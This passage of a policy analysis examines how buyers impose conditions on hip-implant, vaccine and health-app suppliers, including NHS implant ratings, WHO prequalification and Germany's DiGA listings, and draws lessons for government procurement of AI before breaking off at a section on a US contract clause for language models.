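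Makers have to keep submitting new data as the years pass or they lose the rating, usually after a year's grace. A hip maker that stops reporting therefore risks losing sales even if no one has proved that its product is dangerous. Under Medicare's coverage with evidence development, by contrast, a company could keep selling while its study ran late.

The panel worries that good results for most versions of a hip can hide poor results for one of them, which it calls camouflage. Tucker says this happened with some metal-on-metal hips, which makers sold under the same brand as versions with excellent results. The panel therefore requires makers to declare every product code within a brand. AI developers also update models without changing the product's name, so a government would need to know exactly which version a test result came from.

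### How ratings reach hospitals

Companies can legally sell hip implants without a rating, so the pressure to meet the limit comes from NHS purchasing. NICE's *Implementation* applies the 5% limit to all new purchase contracts and asks NHS buyers with older contracts to see whether they can switch. The NHS has a duty to fund what NICE recommends, but that duty does not cover implants that fail to meet the limit.

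One respondent to NICE's consultation on the 2014 guidance complained that the draft didn't formally endorse the panel's ratings as a guide for NHS purchasing. The final guidance sets out the ratings and presents the panel's information as the way for NHS buyers to comply. Tucker describes the ratings as voluntary but says selling an implant without one is "very difficult" in Britain and the Netherlands.

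### The metal-on-metal failure

In a conventional hip implant, a metal ball turns in a plastic cup, which gradually wears away. This wear is a particular problem for younger and more active patients. In the 1990s makers returned to an old design, a metal ball in a metal cup, hoping it would last longer. Some of these implants were total replacements, and others were resurfacings, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of removing it. The Gray Sheet's *Metal-On-Metal Hip Resurfacing Must Meet Revision Criteria* reports that NICE recommended selective use of metal-on-metal resurfacing and asked for more data through a national registry.

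DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched both forms of its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) in Europe in 2003. In some patients, metal debris from the ASR destroyed the soft tissue around the joint. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) estimates that about 10,000 ASRs were implanted in the UK. Cohen puts worldwide sales at more than 93,000.

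Australia's registry was the first to notice the problem, reporting in 2007 that 5.16% of ASR hips had needed revision within two years. By the end of 2009 it had warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times. DePuy blamed surgeons' technique. The US FDA had asked for a clinical study of the resurfacing version, and 4.9% of the patients who received it had fractures within two years. DePuy withdrew its application. France's health agency reviewed the study's results in 2008 and refused to fund the device, but the NHS kept using it.

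England's registry first reported high failure rates for the ASR in 2009, when 7.5% of ASR resurfacings had needed revision within three years. NICE's limit at the time implied a rate of about 3% over the same period. The registry referred the ASR to the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), in April 2010. The MHRA issued an alert about metal-on-metal hips in general but left the ASR on sale.

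DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide that August, citing unpublished data from the British registry that showed 12% of resurfacings and 13% of total replacements had needed revision within five years. Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) report in *Framing the failure of medical implants* that the ten-year revision rate later reached 44%. They estimate that 60,000 patients in England and Wales had received metal-on-metal hips of any make since 2003.

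### Why the limit didn't prevent it

A limit based on long-term results can't screen out new products, because they don't have those results yet. NICE's guidance addressed this by calling for a comparative study before routine use, but surgeons fitted the ASR in thousands of patients without waiting for one. Tucker lists the metal-on-metal hips among the panel's failures and admits that it was too slow to pick up problems with new implants.

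Early warnings are also hard to tell from bad luck. Suppose hospitals use 250 kinds of hip, each in 100 patients, and every kind has a true revision rate of 3% after three years. By chance alone, two or three kinds would show eight or more revisions. A regulator that banned those would be banning sound products. Tony Nargol, a surgeon who had reported problems with the ASR, told Cohen that MHRA officials said they would be sued if they banned it. The MHRA replied that the threat of a lawsuit would never influence its decisions.

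A buyer needs less proof, because it can choose another hip. British surgeons used 256 brands of hip cups and stems in 2013, so patients would have lost little if the NHS had paused purchases of one brand while it investigated. France's refusal shows that a health system could act on the evidence two years before the recall.

Courts can demand more proof than a buyer needs. In the 2018 High Court case, 312 patients sued DePuy over another of its metal-on-metal hips, the Pinnacle, and lost. The judge could not conclude that the Pinnacle was materially more likely to fail within ten years than a comparable hip. A buyer with the same doubt could still have chosen a hip with a longer record.

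Some surgeons stopped using the ASR. Wienroth and colleagues describe how poor results presented at conferences from 2008 onwards probably reduced sales, and DePuy said it decided in 2009 to discontinue the product because of falling demand. But surgeons made these choices individually, and neither of their main professional bodies issued formal guidance before the recall. DePuy later covered the cost of corrective operations for the NHS, according to a Guardian report listed on Newcastle University's *News & Events*. This repaid some of the money, but patients still had to have the surgery.

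### Supervised entry for new implants

After the ASR, surgeons helped to set up Beyond Compliance, a voluntary scheme for implants with no track record. It aims to find faults before many patients have the implant, according to the National Joint Registry's *Beyond Compliance*. Independent reviewers first assess the risks of the design. When a hospital reports an operation to the registry, the system recognises the product code and passes the data to the reviewers. They also receive information on deaths, revisions and how patients say they are doing.

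The reviewers look at every implant in the scheme monthly. Every six months they meet the maker and a surgeon who uses the implant to discuss whether its use should continue. A new hip in the scheme receives the better of two entry ratings, and its maker can apply for a three-year rating once there are enough results. If surgeons had first implanted the ASR in only 150 patients, the Australian failure rate would have meant about eight revisions in two years. Surgeons could have investigated those cases before thousands more people received the implant.

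Tucker says the scheme has identified one implant with an unacceptable design. It also found a possible fault in a knee component, which the maker then redesigned, and a surgeon whose results were making a sound implant look bad. The scheme had eight products in October 2014, and by January 2023 it had taken on about 80, from 22 makers.

The NHS had to keep the scheme optional because of European law on product approval and public purchasing, according to the National Joint Registry's *Highlights*. A maker that stays out can still get the lower entry rating by giving the panel details of its product, which is much less than the comparative study NICE called for in 2000. Tucker describes newer, stricter European rules that require a maker to run a clinical investigation before it gets a CE mark. The MHRA has also consulted on extra conditions for introducing new implants in Britain.

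### What the buyer can take credit for

Hip implants now fail less often, and hospitals rarely use unrated ones. In 2000 the BBC reported that 10% to 15% of NHS hip operations had to be repeated, but it gave no time period, so the figure can't be compared directly with a ten-year rate. Hoogervorst, van Tilburg and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Orthopaedic Data Evaluation Panel (ODEP) Ratings Across 9 Orthopaedic Registries*, report that nearly all the hip implants used in Britain in 2018 had a rating. Tucker counts more than 100 products that have left the market since the panel began, though makers may have withdrawn some of them for commercial reasons. He also counts more than 50 that the panel found unacceptable.

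Hoogervorst and colleagues also compared rated and unrated hips in registries from nine countries or regions. After ten years, surgeons had revised 5.6% of rated cups and 11.8% of unrated ones. For stems, the figures were 6.7% and 8.8%. Rated hips were the safer choice, but this doesn't prove that the ratings made hips better, because makers have more reason to submit products that are already doing well. The ten-year results also come from operations in 2009 or earlier, when metal-on-metal hips were common, and those hips may account for some of the difference.

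The finer distinctions between ratings are less reliable. A* and A hips had similar revision rates overall. When the researchers applied the panel's limits to the combined registry data, only 9 of 30 A* cups and 1 of 20 A* stems met the ten-year standard for an A*. Differences between countries and the inclusion of older operations could explain part of the shortfall. Another possible reason is that makers choose which data to submit, although they must declare the data representative. The researchers recommend that the panel require data from at least two registries that record nearly all operations, and that it disclose its sources for each rating.

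Failures also fell because makers developed tougher plastics and surgeons abandoned most resurfacing after its poor results became known. *Have the media influenced the use of hip resurfacing arthroplasty?* cites registry data showing that 6.3% of resurfacings needed revision within five years, compared with 2% of hips fixed with cement. Resurfacing fell from 10.8% of hip replacements in 2006 to 0.7% in 2016. The NHS deserves some credit for this decline because the registry made the failures visible, but the rating system had not kept these hips out of use.

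### Use abroad

The Netherlands joined the rating system in 2015. Poolman, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *World Report*, describe a national policy of routinely using implants rated 5A or higher. A new hip needs five years of results to qualify, so this policy is stricter than asking for any rating. Dutch revision rates have fallen, but the country's strong registry and its use of precise X-ray measurements to detect loose implants early may also have contributed.

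The panel now rates products from around the world, including some that British hospitals don't use. ORTHOWORLD reports that a ceramic resurfacing hip, ReCerf, has earned a 5A* with data from several countries, so resurfacing may still be viable without metal-on-metal bearings. In December 2024 the panel approved the use of American registry data for three-year and five-year ratings, according to AAOS's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Makers can therefore use one set of follow-up data to help sell a hip in several countries, which gives them more reason to meet the NHS's demands.

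## WHO and UNICEF: factory inspections and heat monitors on vaccine vials

Vaccine buyers can't rely on failure rates in patients, as the NHS does with hip implants, because a bad batch could reach thousands of healthy children before anyone noticed. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, therefore buys only vaccines that the World Health Organization (WHO) has prequalified. WHO reviews the evidence on each vaccine, has samples tested and inspects the factory. It began doing this for UNICEF in 1987 and now covers medicines, diagnostic tests and mosquito nets as well. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) estimates that 70% of countries have regulators too weak to oversee medicines and vaccines effectively.

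### Buying together

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for lower-income countries, does most of its buying through UNICEF. Countries can use Gavi's money to buy vaccines themselves, but few purchases happen that way. A separate fund run by the Pan American Health Organization buys for Latin America and the Caribbean.

Small countries that pool their purchases can set conditions that none of them could set alone. Suppose 20 countries each need a million doses a year at $3, and a dose costs $1 to make. The manufacturer earns $2 million a year from each country. If one country demands a $10 million factory improvement, the manufacturer needs five years of sales there to recover the money, and it may prefer to lose the customer. If all 20 buy through one agency that makes the same demand, the manufacturer stands to lose $40 million a year by refusing and can recover the cost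 of the improvement in three months. It also faces one team of inspectors instead of 20. Governments could pool AI purchases in the same way.

WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that more than 2.8 billion doses of prequalified vaccines were delivered to 99 countries in 2025. *Emerging vaccine manufacturers are innovating for the next decade* cites an estimate that the market opened by prequalification was worth $2.1 billion in 2016, and reports that manufacturers in developing countries supply more than half of UNICEF's doses. Some of these manufacturers depend heavily on one product. The Indian company Shantha Biotechnics won a three-year UNICEF contract in 2009 for its vaccine Shan5, which made up about three-quarters of its €90 million annual sales, according to Pharmafile's *WHO delists Sanofi-Aventis combo vaccine*.

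Buying together lowered prices less than Gavi had hoped. Shan5 is a pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases, including diphtheria and whooping cough. *Vaccine supply and procurement strategy for the period 2011-2015* (Nguyen and Furrer, 2011) reports that the average price of such vaccines fell 29%, from $3.62 a dose in 2007 to a projected $2.58 in 2011. Outside evaluators still called prices an "area of weak performance", because Gavi had assumed that a big market would bring them down quickly without further effort.

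### From dossier to delisting

Buyers oblige companies to let WHO's inspectors in. WHO is not a regulator, and no law requires companies to admit them. Gavi requires prequalification for every vaccine it funds through the UN, and *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that UNICEF and the Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, typically require it too. Some buyers accept approval by a trusted national regulator instead. Many governments also consult WHO's list when buying with their own money, so a listing can bring sales well beyond the UN.

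Before WHO will consider a vaccine, a regulator that WHO has assessed must license it in its home country. The vaccine must also be on WHO's list of priority products. The company submits a dossier, which WHO's experts review, and laboratories under contract to WHO test samples. Inspectors then visit the factory. According to WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, they check production, quality control and quality management, and whether the vaccine meets the specifications in UN tenders. A WHO official quoted in *Immunization strategies to prevent malaria in pregnancy* put the standard review at nine months of WHO's own time, or three if WHO can use a trusted regulator's assessment.

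A listing has no expiry date, but the company has to keep earning it. The current rules, WHO's *Procedure for assessing the acceptability, in principle, of vaccines*, date from 2013, and a draft replacement from WHO (2026) sets out the continuing duties in detail:

| Duty or check | Timing in the draft |
|---|---|
| Company reports serious adverse events and quality complaints | Within 15 days |
| Company reports changes, production data and stability tests | Every year |
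| Laboratories test three to five batches | At least once a year |
| Inspectors return to the factory | Typically every three years, sooner if WHO sees a reason |

Companies need WHO's approval before making some changes to the product or factory. If a company breaks the rules or refuses an inspection, WHO can watch it more closely, advise UN agencies to suspend purchases, or take the vaccine off the list.

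Each listing covers one product. If a company passes its technology to another manufacturer, the second company's vaccine needs its own prequalification, even if the recipe is the same.

### Two delistings in a year

In June 2011 WHO inspectors visited a factory in Lalru, India, where Panacea Biotec made ingredients for its combination vaccines. Gavi's *Panacea Biotec Easyfive pentavalent vaccine loses WHO prequalification* (2011) reports that they found "serious inadequacies in quality assurance processes". Records were poor, testing was deficient, and people at various levels of the company took too little responsibility for quality. WHO asked Panacea to hold its shipments while a special committee reviewed the findings. On 17 August it delisted three vaccines, including Easyfive, Panacea's pentavalent vaccine. The company's shares fell 20%, according to PharmAsia News' *WHO Delists Panacea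 Biotec's Combination Vaccines From Pre-qualified List* (2011).

WHO's laboratories had tested batches of the vaccine and found no defects, so a buyer that only tested products would have kept buying. The inspectors objected to how the factory was run, which made a future defect more likely and harder to catch. WHO told countries to keep using the doses they already had, because children who missed their vaccinations risked dying of the diseases. The penalty therefore fell on Panacea's future sales. Although the inspection had examined the company's management, WHO penalized only the affected products and left four of Panacea's oral polio vaccines on the list.

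Panacea had been one of only four companies supplying pentavalent vaccine to Gavi's countries. UNICEF found enough doses elsewhere to fill the immediate gap, but this was the second loss in a year. In August 2010 WHO had delisted Shan5 because of sediment in the vials, after rejecting Shantha's plan to fix the problem. In *UNICEF vaccine procurement*, a presentation to manufacturers, Mathews put 2011 demand at 127 million doses, of which UNICEF had 77 million under contract. UNICEF was trying to secure another 50 million because of "changes in the supply base". The loss of Shan5 probably explains much of that shortfall.

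Countries' preferences had made it harder to replace a supplier. Many wanted pentavalent vaccine as a ready-to-use liquid, and Nguyen and Furrer say this split the market and left fewer companies to choose from. After Panacea's delisting, WHO warned that more countries might have to accept a version with a freeze-dried component, which health workers must mix before use. It also prioritized assessing new pentavalent vaccines.

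Even so, in November 2011 Nguyen and Furrer reported that Gavi had met countries' demand for pentavalent vaccine without interruption for more than five years. Panacea blamed the delisting for a fall in its vaccine revenue and began correcting the faults. WHO inspected its factories again in early 2013 and cleared the pentavalent vaccine for relisting, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *WHO gives nod to Panacea Biotec's Easyfive TT*.

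WHO could be strict because UNICEF had other suppliers. If UNICEF had given one company the whole market, as Pharmac does with many older drugs, it might have had to choose between buying from a badly run factory and going without vaccine. Keeping a third or fourth supplier in business may cost more per dose, but it makes the threat of delisting much more believable.

### A label that darkens with heat

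Many vaccines lose their strength if they get too warm, and a health worker can't see the damage. *The vaccine vial monitor*, by the health technology non-profit PATH, describes how workers used to throw away good vaccine because they suspected it had overheated and had no way to check. The vaccine vial monitor is a small heat-sensitive label that starts out light and darkens as the vial is exposed to heat. Once it is dark enough, the worker discards the vial.

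UNICEF began buying oral polio vaccine with these monitors in 1996. Vaccine makers had reasons to be wary of them. According to Pharmacy Times' *Vaccine vial monitor systems critical in polio eradication effort*, a single company, TempTime, made all the monitors as late as 2008, so a fault or price rise would have affected every vaccine maker that used them. Vaccine makers also had to buy and attach the labels, while the savings went to whoever ran the clinics. A company that added monitors voluntarily could have lost a tender to a cheaper rival. When the buyer requires monitors in the tender, every bidder has the same extra cost and can include it in the price.

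The requirement spread slowly. According to a presentation by Zebra (2023), which now sells the monitors, WHO and UNICEF jointly urged governments, donors and charities in 2007 to make monitors a minimum requirement for buying vaccines. WHO made them a "critical" characteristic for prequalification in 2012, 16 years after the first purchases. WHO rejects a vaccine that lacks a mandatory characteristic, but it considers a vaccine that lacks a critical one case by case and may still accept it.

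Each monitor cost about 5 cents in 2008. A ten-dose vial of pentavalent vaccine cost about $25.80 at the 2011 price, so the monitors paid for themselves if they kept one vial in roughly 500 from being thrown away needlessly. For a cheaper vaccine, they would have to save a larger share of vials. After an earthquake near Yogyakarta, Indonesia, knocked out refrigerators in May 2006, health workers used the monitors to identify vaccine that was still good and saved up to 50,000 doses, according to UN News' *UN agencies call for increased use of vaccine monitors*.

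WHO and UNICEF estimated that the monitors saved at least $5 million a year worldwide. Monitors for 100 million vials cost the same amount, so the estimate doesn't prove a net saving unless it already accounts for their cost. But it also leaves out much of their benefit, since a worker who discards a spoiled vial protects children who would otherwise have received a useless vaccine.

UNICEF could require monitors on the vaccines it bought, but WHO and UNICEF could only urge countries that bought their own vaccines to put the same condition in their tenders.

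### Who pays the inspectors

UNICEF used to be the main funder of vaccine prequalification, while medicine prequalification relied on the Gates Foundation and Unitaid, an international health funder. In 2017 WHO introduced broader fees for manufacturers. RAPS's *WHO to add $20m in industry fees* reported a forecast that these would raise about $20 million a year, half of the programme's running costs. WHO says more than 500 manufacturers have paid $144 million since 2017, or about $16 million a year. The share of costs this covers is uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* put it at about 30% of a budget of $30 million to $40 million, which implies somewhat lower fee income than WHO reports.

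Prequalification fees are small compared with the sales they can lead to. In 2026 the maker of a medical device pays $18,700 for a full assessment and $4,400 a year after that, according to WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees*. For syringes, vaccine refrigerators and similar equipment, WHO's *How much does it cost to get an immunization device prequalified* lists assessment fees that are mostly between $2,000 and $3,200.

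An inspector that depends on fees from the companies it inspects may be tempted to go easy on them. Pink Sheet's *New WHO Prequalification Fees To Reap $20m A Year* reports that Health Action International, a campaign group, called for safeguards when WHO announced the new fee system. One safeguard is that WHO's fees for diagnostic tests are non-refundable, so it keeps the assessment fee whatever it decides. However, it collects annual fees only from products that stay on the list.

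Under the draft procedure, WHO alone decides whether to inspect a site in person and chooses the inspection team, usually one of its own inspectors and some outside experts who must meet its conflict-of-interest rules. The national regulator may send observers. Companies can object to the experts proposed to review their dossier, but once the review begins they must communicate with those experts through WHO staff. WHO publishes summaries of its inspections, but first agrees the contents with the manufacturer to avoid revealing confidential information, which gives the company some influence over what the public learns.

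Buyers can bias the process too. UNICEF, Gavi and the Global Fund all help fund the department, and a buyer short of vaccine may want a lenient inspection. The two Indian delistings suggest WHO could resist this pressure, since it removed a second supplier while UNICEF was still replacing the first.

### After the aid cuts

Cuts in foreign aid forced WHO to reorganise in June 2025, and 35 experienced people left the department that runs prequalification. The department merged teams and stopped investing in a department-wide quality management system, although it expects manufacturers to maintain such systems.

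WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, including visits to 15 vaccine sites, and prequalified nine vaccines. Fifty of the inspections were desk assessments, in which staff reviewed the findings of other trusted regulators without visiting. The draft procedure would extend this approach. For a vaccine licensed by a regulator that WHO fully trusts and that agrees to share its reports, WHO would normally rely on that regulator's factory inspection and add its own check of the UN's tender requirements. This saves money and spares the company a duplicate visit, but a mistake by the national regulator is less likely to be discovered.

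WHO also plans to charge manufacturers a larger share of the work's cost. Its fees have not kept up with the growing workload, and some companies pay late or not at all. It expects to decide on a new fee system in 2026 and introduce it in January 2028. Higher fees would make the inspectors less dependent on donors, but they could discourage companies whose products earn little.

But fees can't replace the money that buys the vaccines. Nguyen and Furrer warned in 2011 that if Gavi ran short of funds, its orders would be harder for manufacturers to predict and it would lose some of its influence over the market.

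## Germany's health apps: temporary listing and proof within a year

Germany's public health insurers have been buying health apps since 2020. Such software changes far more often than a vaccine or a hip implant. A doctor can prescribe an app for depression, back pain or obesity, and the patient's insurer pays the full cost. According to *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025), Germany was the first country to build such apps into its public insurance system. The insurers are separate organisations, but one association negotiates prices for all of them.

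### Getting on the list

The Digital Healthcare Act of 2019 created the scheme. A company applies to BfArM, the federal agency for medicines and medical devices, which normally decides within three months. BfArM checks the app's safety, function, data protection and security, and whether it can exchange data with other systems. The company must also show that the app helps patients. The benefit can be medical, such as less pain, or it can be help with managing their care, such as remembering to take their medicine.

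An app with enough evidence gets a permanent listing. If the evidence is only preliminary, BfArM can list the app temporarily for 12 months, and can extend this to 24. If the proof doesn't arrive in time, BfArM is supposed to remove the app. Only apps in the two lower risk classes can get a temporary listing. Apps in the next class up, which the scheme has admitted since 2024, need proof from the start.

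Many companies seem to fail at the first step. According to a draft regulation from the health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium), there have been more than 200 applicants since May 2020, but only 56 apps were listed in December 2024.

Unlike Medicare under coverage with evidence development, German insurers pay for everyone with a prescription while the company runs its trial separately. Patients get the app sooner, but the trial may lose its comparison group, because people assigned to wait for the app can ask their own doctor for it.

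The insurers can't refuse a listed app, just as the NHS can't refuse a drug that NICE recommends. They don't judge the evidence either. When their annual report discussed the evidence, the app makers' association asked them to delete the chapter, saying that assessing evidence is BfArM's job (SVDGV, 2025).

### The maker's price and the negotiated price

The maker sets its own price for the first 12 months. From the thirteenth month, insurers pay a price that their association negotiates with the maker, or that an arbitration board sets if the two sides can't agree. The association can't negotiate until the trial period ends, so insurers keep paying the maker's price until then. The new price applies retroactively from the thirteenth month, and the maker owes insurers the difference. If the app fails, the new price is usually zero, but the maker still keeps the first year's money.

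The insurers' association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), reports that 40 apps had a negotiated or arbitrated price by the end of 2025. Their makers had charged an average of €552, usually for 90 days of use, and the new prices averaged €227. These are some examples:

| App | Condition | Maker's highest price | Negotiated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invirto | Anxiety | €620.00 | €220.00 |
| HelloBetter Panik | Panic disorder | €599.00 | €230.00 |
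| Oviva Direkt | Obesity | €445.00 | €220.90 |
| deprexis | Depression | €297.50 | €228.00 |
| Vivira | Back pain | €239.96 | €206.79 |
| Kalmeda | Tinnitus | €203.97 | €189.00 |

The makers' own prices ranged from €204 to €2,077, but all 40 negotiated prices fall between €185 and €260. Sippli and colleagues point out that the price doesn't depend on how much an app helps, so makers have a strong reason to prove some benefit but little reason to show that it is large. With NICE, by contrast, better evidence can support a higher price.

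Germany also caps what insurers pay for groups of similar apps before a price is negotiated. The caps have rarely lowered prices, partly because the formula uses only the prices makers chose themselves. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt.

The refund rule is a problem for small companies. Suppose 5,000 patients use an app in each of its first two years at €552, and the trial takes both years. The maker collects €2.76 million a year. If the app succeeds and its price falls to €227, the maker owes about €1.6 million for the second year. If the app fails, the maker owes all €2.76 million from the second year just as its sales to insurers stop, and may already have spent the money. Nine app makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025.

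### What happened to 74 apps

BfArM listed 74 apps between September 2020 and the end of 2025:

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Permanent after a temporary listing | 34 |
| Still listed temporarily | 10 |
| Removed | 16 |

Of the 50 apps that had completed a temporary listing, about two-thirds won a permanent one, though one in five of those was listed for a narrower use than its maker had wanted. Temporary listings lasted 20 months on average, well over the planned year but short by Medicare's standards, probably because an app without proof eventually loses its place.

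Removal doesn't always follow a failed trial. The insurers say that all 16 removed apps failed to prove a benefit. But Sippli and colleagues found that of the 11 apps BfArM had removed by June 2025, six lacked evidence, one had an unfinished trial and four had left at the maker's request. Some of those four makers may have expected bad results, and others may have found the business unprofitable.

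Insurers spent €171 million on apps in 2025 and €401 million in total. They calculate that they would have paid €119 million less if the average negotiated price had applied from the first day. Of that sum, €56 million was for first-year use, which makers don't have to refund. First-year spending on apps that BfArM later removed came to only €7.5 million, about 2% of the total. The insurers have therefore lost much more by overpaying for apps that stayed listed than by paying for the ones BfArM removed.

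### Randomised trials with weak comparisons

Every maker of a permanently listed app submitted randomised trials, according to SVDGV (2026). But Sippli and colleagues found serious weaknesses in the 23 approval studies available by March 2024. All 23 reported medium to large effects. The risk of bias was high in 21 of them because of how researchers measured the outcome, and in 15 because of missing data. On average, 21.7% of people given the app dropped out, compared with 11.8% of those in the comparison groups. If the people who dropped out were those the app wasn't helping, the results would overstate its benefit.

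*Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review in which 22 of 36 studies compared the app with a waiting list. Most of the trials rely on patients' ratings of their own health, and people who know they are waiting may give more pessimistic ratings. A dummy app would be a fairer comparison, but few studies keep patients from knowing which group they are in.

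Germany is stricter with drugs than with health apps. A joint committee of the health system decides which existing treatment a new drug must beat, whereas app makers choose what their app is compared with.

### Oviva Direkt and sinCephalea

BfArM temporarily listed Oviva Direkt, a weight-loss app, in October 2021 and made the listing permanent after 21 months. In the trial of 168 participants, half used the app for three months, while the other half received their usual care and then got the app. During the temporary listing, the maker raised the app's price from €345 to €445, and the negotiated price is about half of that.

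In 2025 patients activated Oviva Direkt about 307,000 times, which was 44% of all app use and cost insurers €67.7 million. Oviva argues in its *Neuer GKV-Bericht* (2026) that this growth reflects an unmet need for obesity treatment. The insurers blame marketing, including services in which patients fill in a short online questionnaire and then have a video call with a doctor who has never treated them. Need can't fully explain the growth, because zanadio, an older app for the same condition at almost the same price, had only about 25,000 activations. A trial in which 84 people used the app is also thin evidence for such wide use, especially if some users differ from the people in the trial.

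sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraines, lost its place. BfArM listed it temporarily in October 2022 and removed it two years later, having concluded that the maker hadn't shown a benefit. A court then ordered BfArM to put it back while the maker's lawsuit continued, and the insurers went on paying €690 per prescription. The company entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025. The insurers may be owed more than €10 million and don't expect to get it back. A state court's decision finally ended the listing in January 2026.

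BfArM doesn't publish its assessments of trials, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it was right about sinCephalea. New rules at least require the public directory of apps to include the reasons for a removal.

### When the software changes

An app can change a great deal after its trial. The studies that Sippli and colleagues reviewed took place between 2012 and 2022, so some patients may now be using software very different from the version researchers tested.

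Makers must notify BfArM of substantial changes. The current definition is in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), which took effect on 1 February 2026. A change is substantial if it significantly affects any of these:

- the app's safety, function or quality
- data protection or security
- the evidence that the app helps patients, including which patients the evidence covers

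Such a change can reopen the question of whether the app still qualifies. The agency, BfArM, warns in its guidance that an app may lose its listing if the maker doesn't keep up with data protection requirements.

Most changes to an app's directory entry also count as substantial, but small editorial corrections need only a simple notice. Makers must bundle these notices and can send them four times a year for each app. A bug fix that affects neither the directory entry nor any of the three areas above isn't substantial, so the maker can release it without telling BfArM.

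Whether a change counts as substantial depends on its effects, regardless of how much code is new. Replacing the language model behind a therapy chatbot would probably count, because the advice could change even if the screens looked the same. But the maker is the first to judge, and it has a reason to call a change minor if reporting it could endanger the app's listing. A government using this rule for AI would need to test new versions itself to catch changes that the developer had wrongly called minor.

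### Tying part of the price to results

A 2024 law, the Digital Act, requires part of the negotiated price to depend on results. The share must be at least 20%, according to VDGH (2026), an industry association that wants Parliament to repeal the rule. At the average negotiated price, 20% is about €45 per prescription.

The law set January 2026 as the start of outcome-linked payment, but makers of permanently listed apps don't have to submit their first data until April 2027. Those data cover how long and how often patients use the app and how many stop, which normally means three weeks without use. Patients' ratings of their own health and of the app are due in April 2028. By October 2026 the makers' association was saying that outcome-linked payment would apply only from 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026).

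Insurers and makers rarely agree about apps, but their associations jointly complained to the health minister about the bureaucracy this plan would create (*Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V*, 2025). VDGH adds that the results will be biased because patients can choose whether to answer the questions. The makers also collect the data themselves, and there is no untreated group for comparison, a weakness that helped make the British scheme for multiple sclerosis drugs unworkable. The German Society of Internal Medicine, however, supports the measurements as a source of evidence from everyday care (DGIM's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung*, 2025).

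The measurements may be more useful for monitoring than for setting prices. If many more patients stopped using an app soon after an update, BfArM would have a reason to ask what changed. However, the reporting duty doesn't cover temporarily listed apps, whose benefit is least certain. Their makers have to record usage only within their trials.

In October 2026 lawmakers were considering a simpler discount, equal to the share of users who stop within the first 28 days. If 30% of users stopped, a price of €227 would fall to €159. Makers object that some patients stop using an app because they reach their goal early or go into hospital. The discount would be easy to calculate, but it would reward a maker for keeping patients on an app that wasn't helping them.

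### Who should pay for the trial period

The insurers want to abolish temporary listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. They argue that insurance contributions should pay for proven treatments, not subsidise an industry. The AOK group of insurers made similar demands in August 2026 and also wants patients to pay part of the cost, according to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices*.

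Makers say the terms are already driving companies out. Pharma Deutschland's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) stärken statt ausbremsen* (2026) cites a survey showing that app makers are under economic pressure, and calls for reliable payment and less bureaucracy. BVMed, which represents device makers, calls the insurers' account of high prices one-sided and says the requirements are demanding and sometimes unclear.

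The insurers have a better case for lowering first-year prices than for abolishing temporary listing. Lower prices would remove most of the overpayment, and makers would owe much smaller refunds if their apps succeeded. Abolishing temporary listing would save less money and keep out more apps, since 60 of the 74 apps entered that way and 34 of those later met BfArM's standard. But lower first-year prices would leave small companies with less money for trials, and the trials are already weak.

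Prices during the trial period can fall without a change in the law. In 2025 several makers cut their prices substantially after the first year, while their trials were still running, which reduced the refunds they might later owe.

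## The US civilian government's contract clause for AI

The US government has put its conditions for AI vendors into a contract clause, whereas Germany wrote its conditions for health apps into law. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the federal government can buy from. Since 19 October 2026, it has had to include clause 552.239-7001 in new contracts for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The government had earlier used its purchases to push for safer cars, and those standards soon spread to the whole market. It also used them to push for more secure software, but that rule lasted less than four years.

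### Cars and software

In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars that the federal government bought. GSA issued 17 the next year, covering features such as padded dashboards, door latches and steering columns that absorb impact. The government bought only a tiny share of American cars, so carmakers could have fitted the equipment only to those and kept selling less safe cars to everyone else. But in 1966 Congress ordered national standards for all new cars and told the regulator to start from existing standards. The regulator issued the first ones in January 1967 and drew heavily on GSA's list.

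GSA's standards were only one cause of the national law. Road deaths were rising, and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) had turned the carmakers' neglect of safety into a public scandal. The purchasing law gave the regulator something to copy and made it harder for carmakers to argue that they couldn't build such cars, since they were already designing them for the federal government.

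The software rule followed a spying operation, discovered in 2020, in which Russian hackers put malicious code into an update of SolarWinds software that several federal agencies used. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use only software whose maker had attested to following secure development practices. A company could usually meet the requirement by signing a form, with no outside audit. In January 2025 President Biden ordered that companies also supply evidence for what they signed, but President Trump cancelled that plan five months later.

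In January 2026 OMB withdrew the attestation rule, calling the process unproven and burdensome and arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what to ask for based on its own view of the risk, and may still use the old form. OMB had a point, because a careless company can sign a form as easily as a careful one. Biden's plan to check the evidence would have dealt with that weakness, but the government dropped it before anyone could see whether it worked. A president could end the software rule without Congress because, unlike the car standards, it rested only on executive orders and memos.

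### From the March draft to the final text

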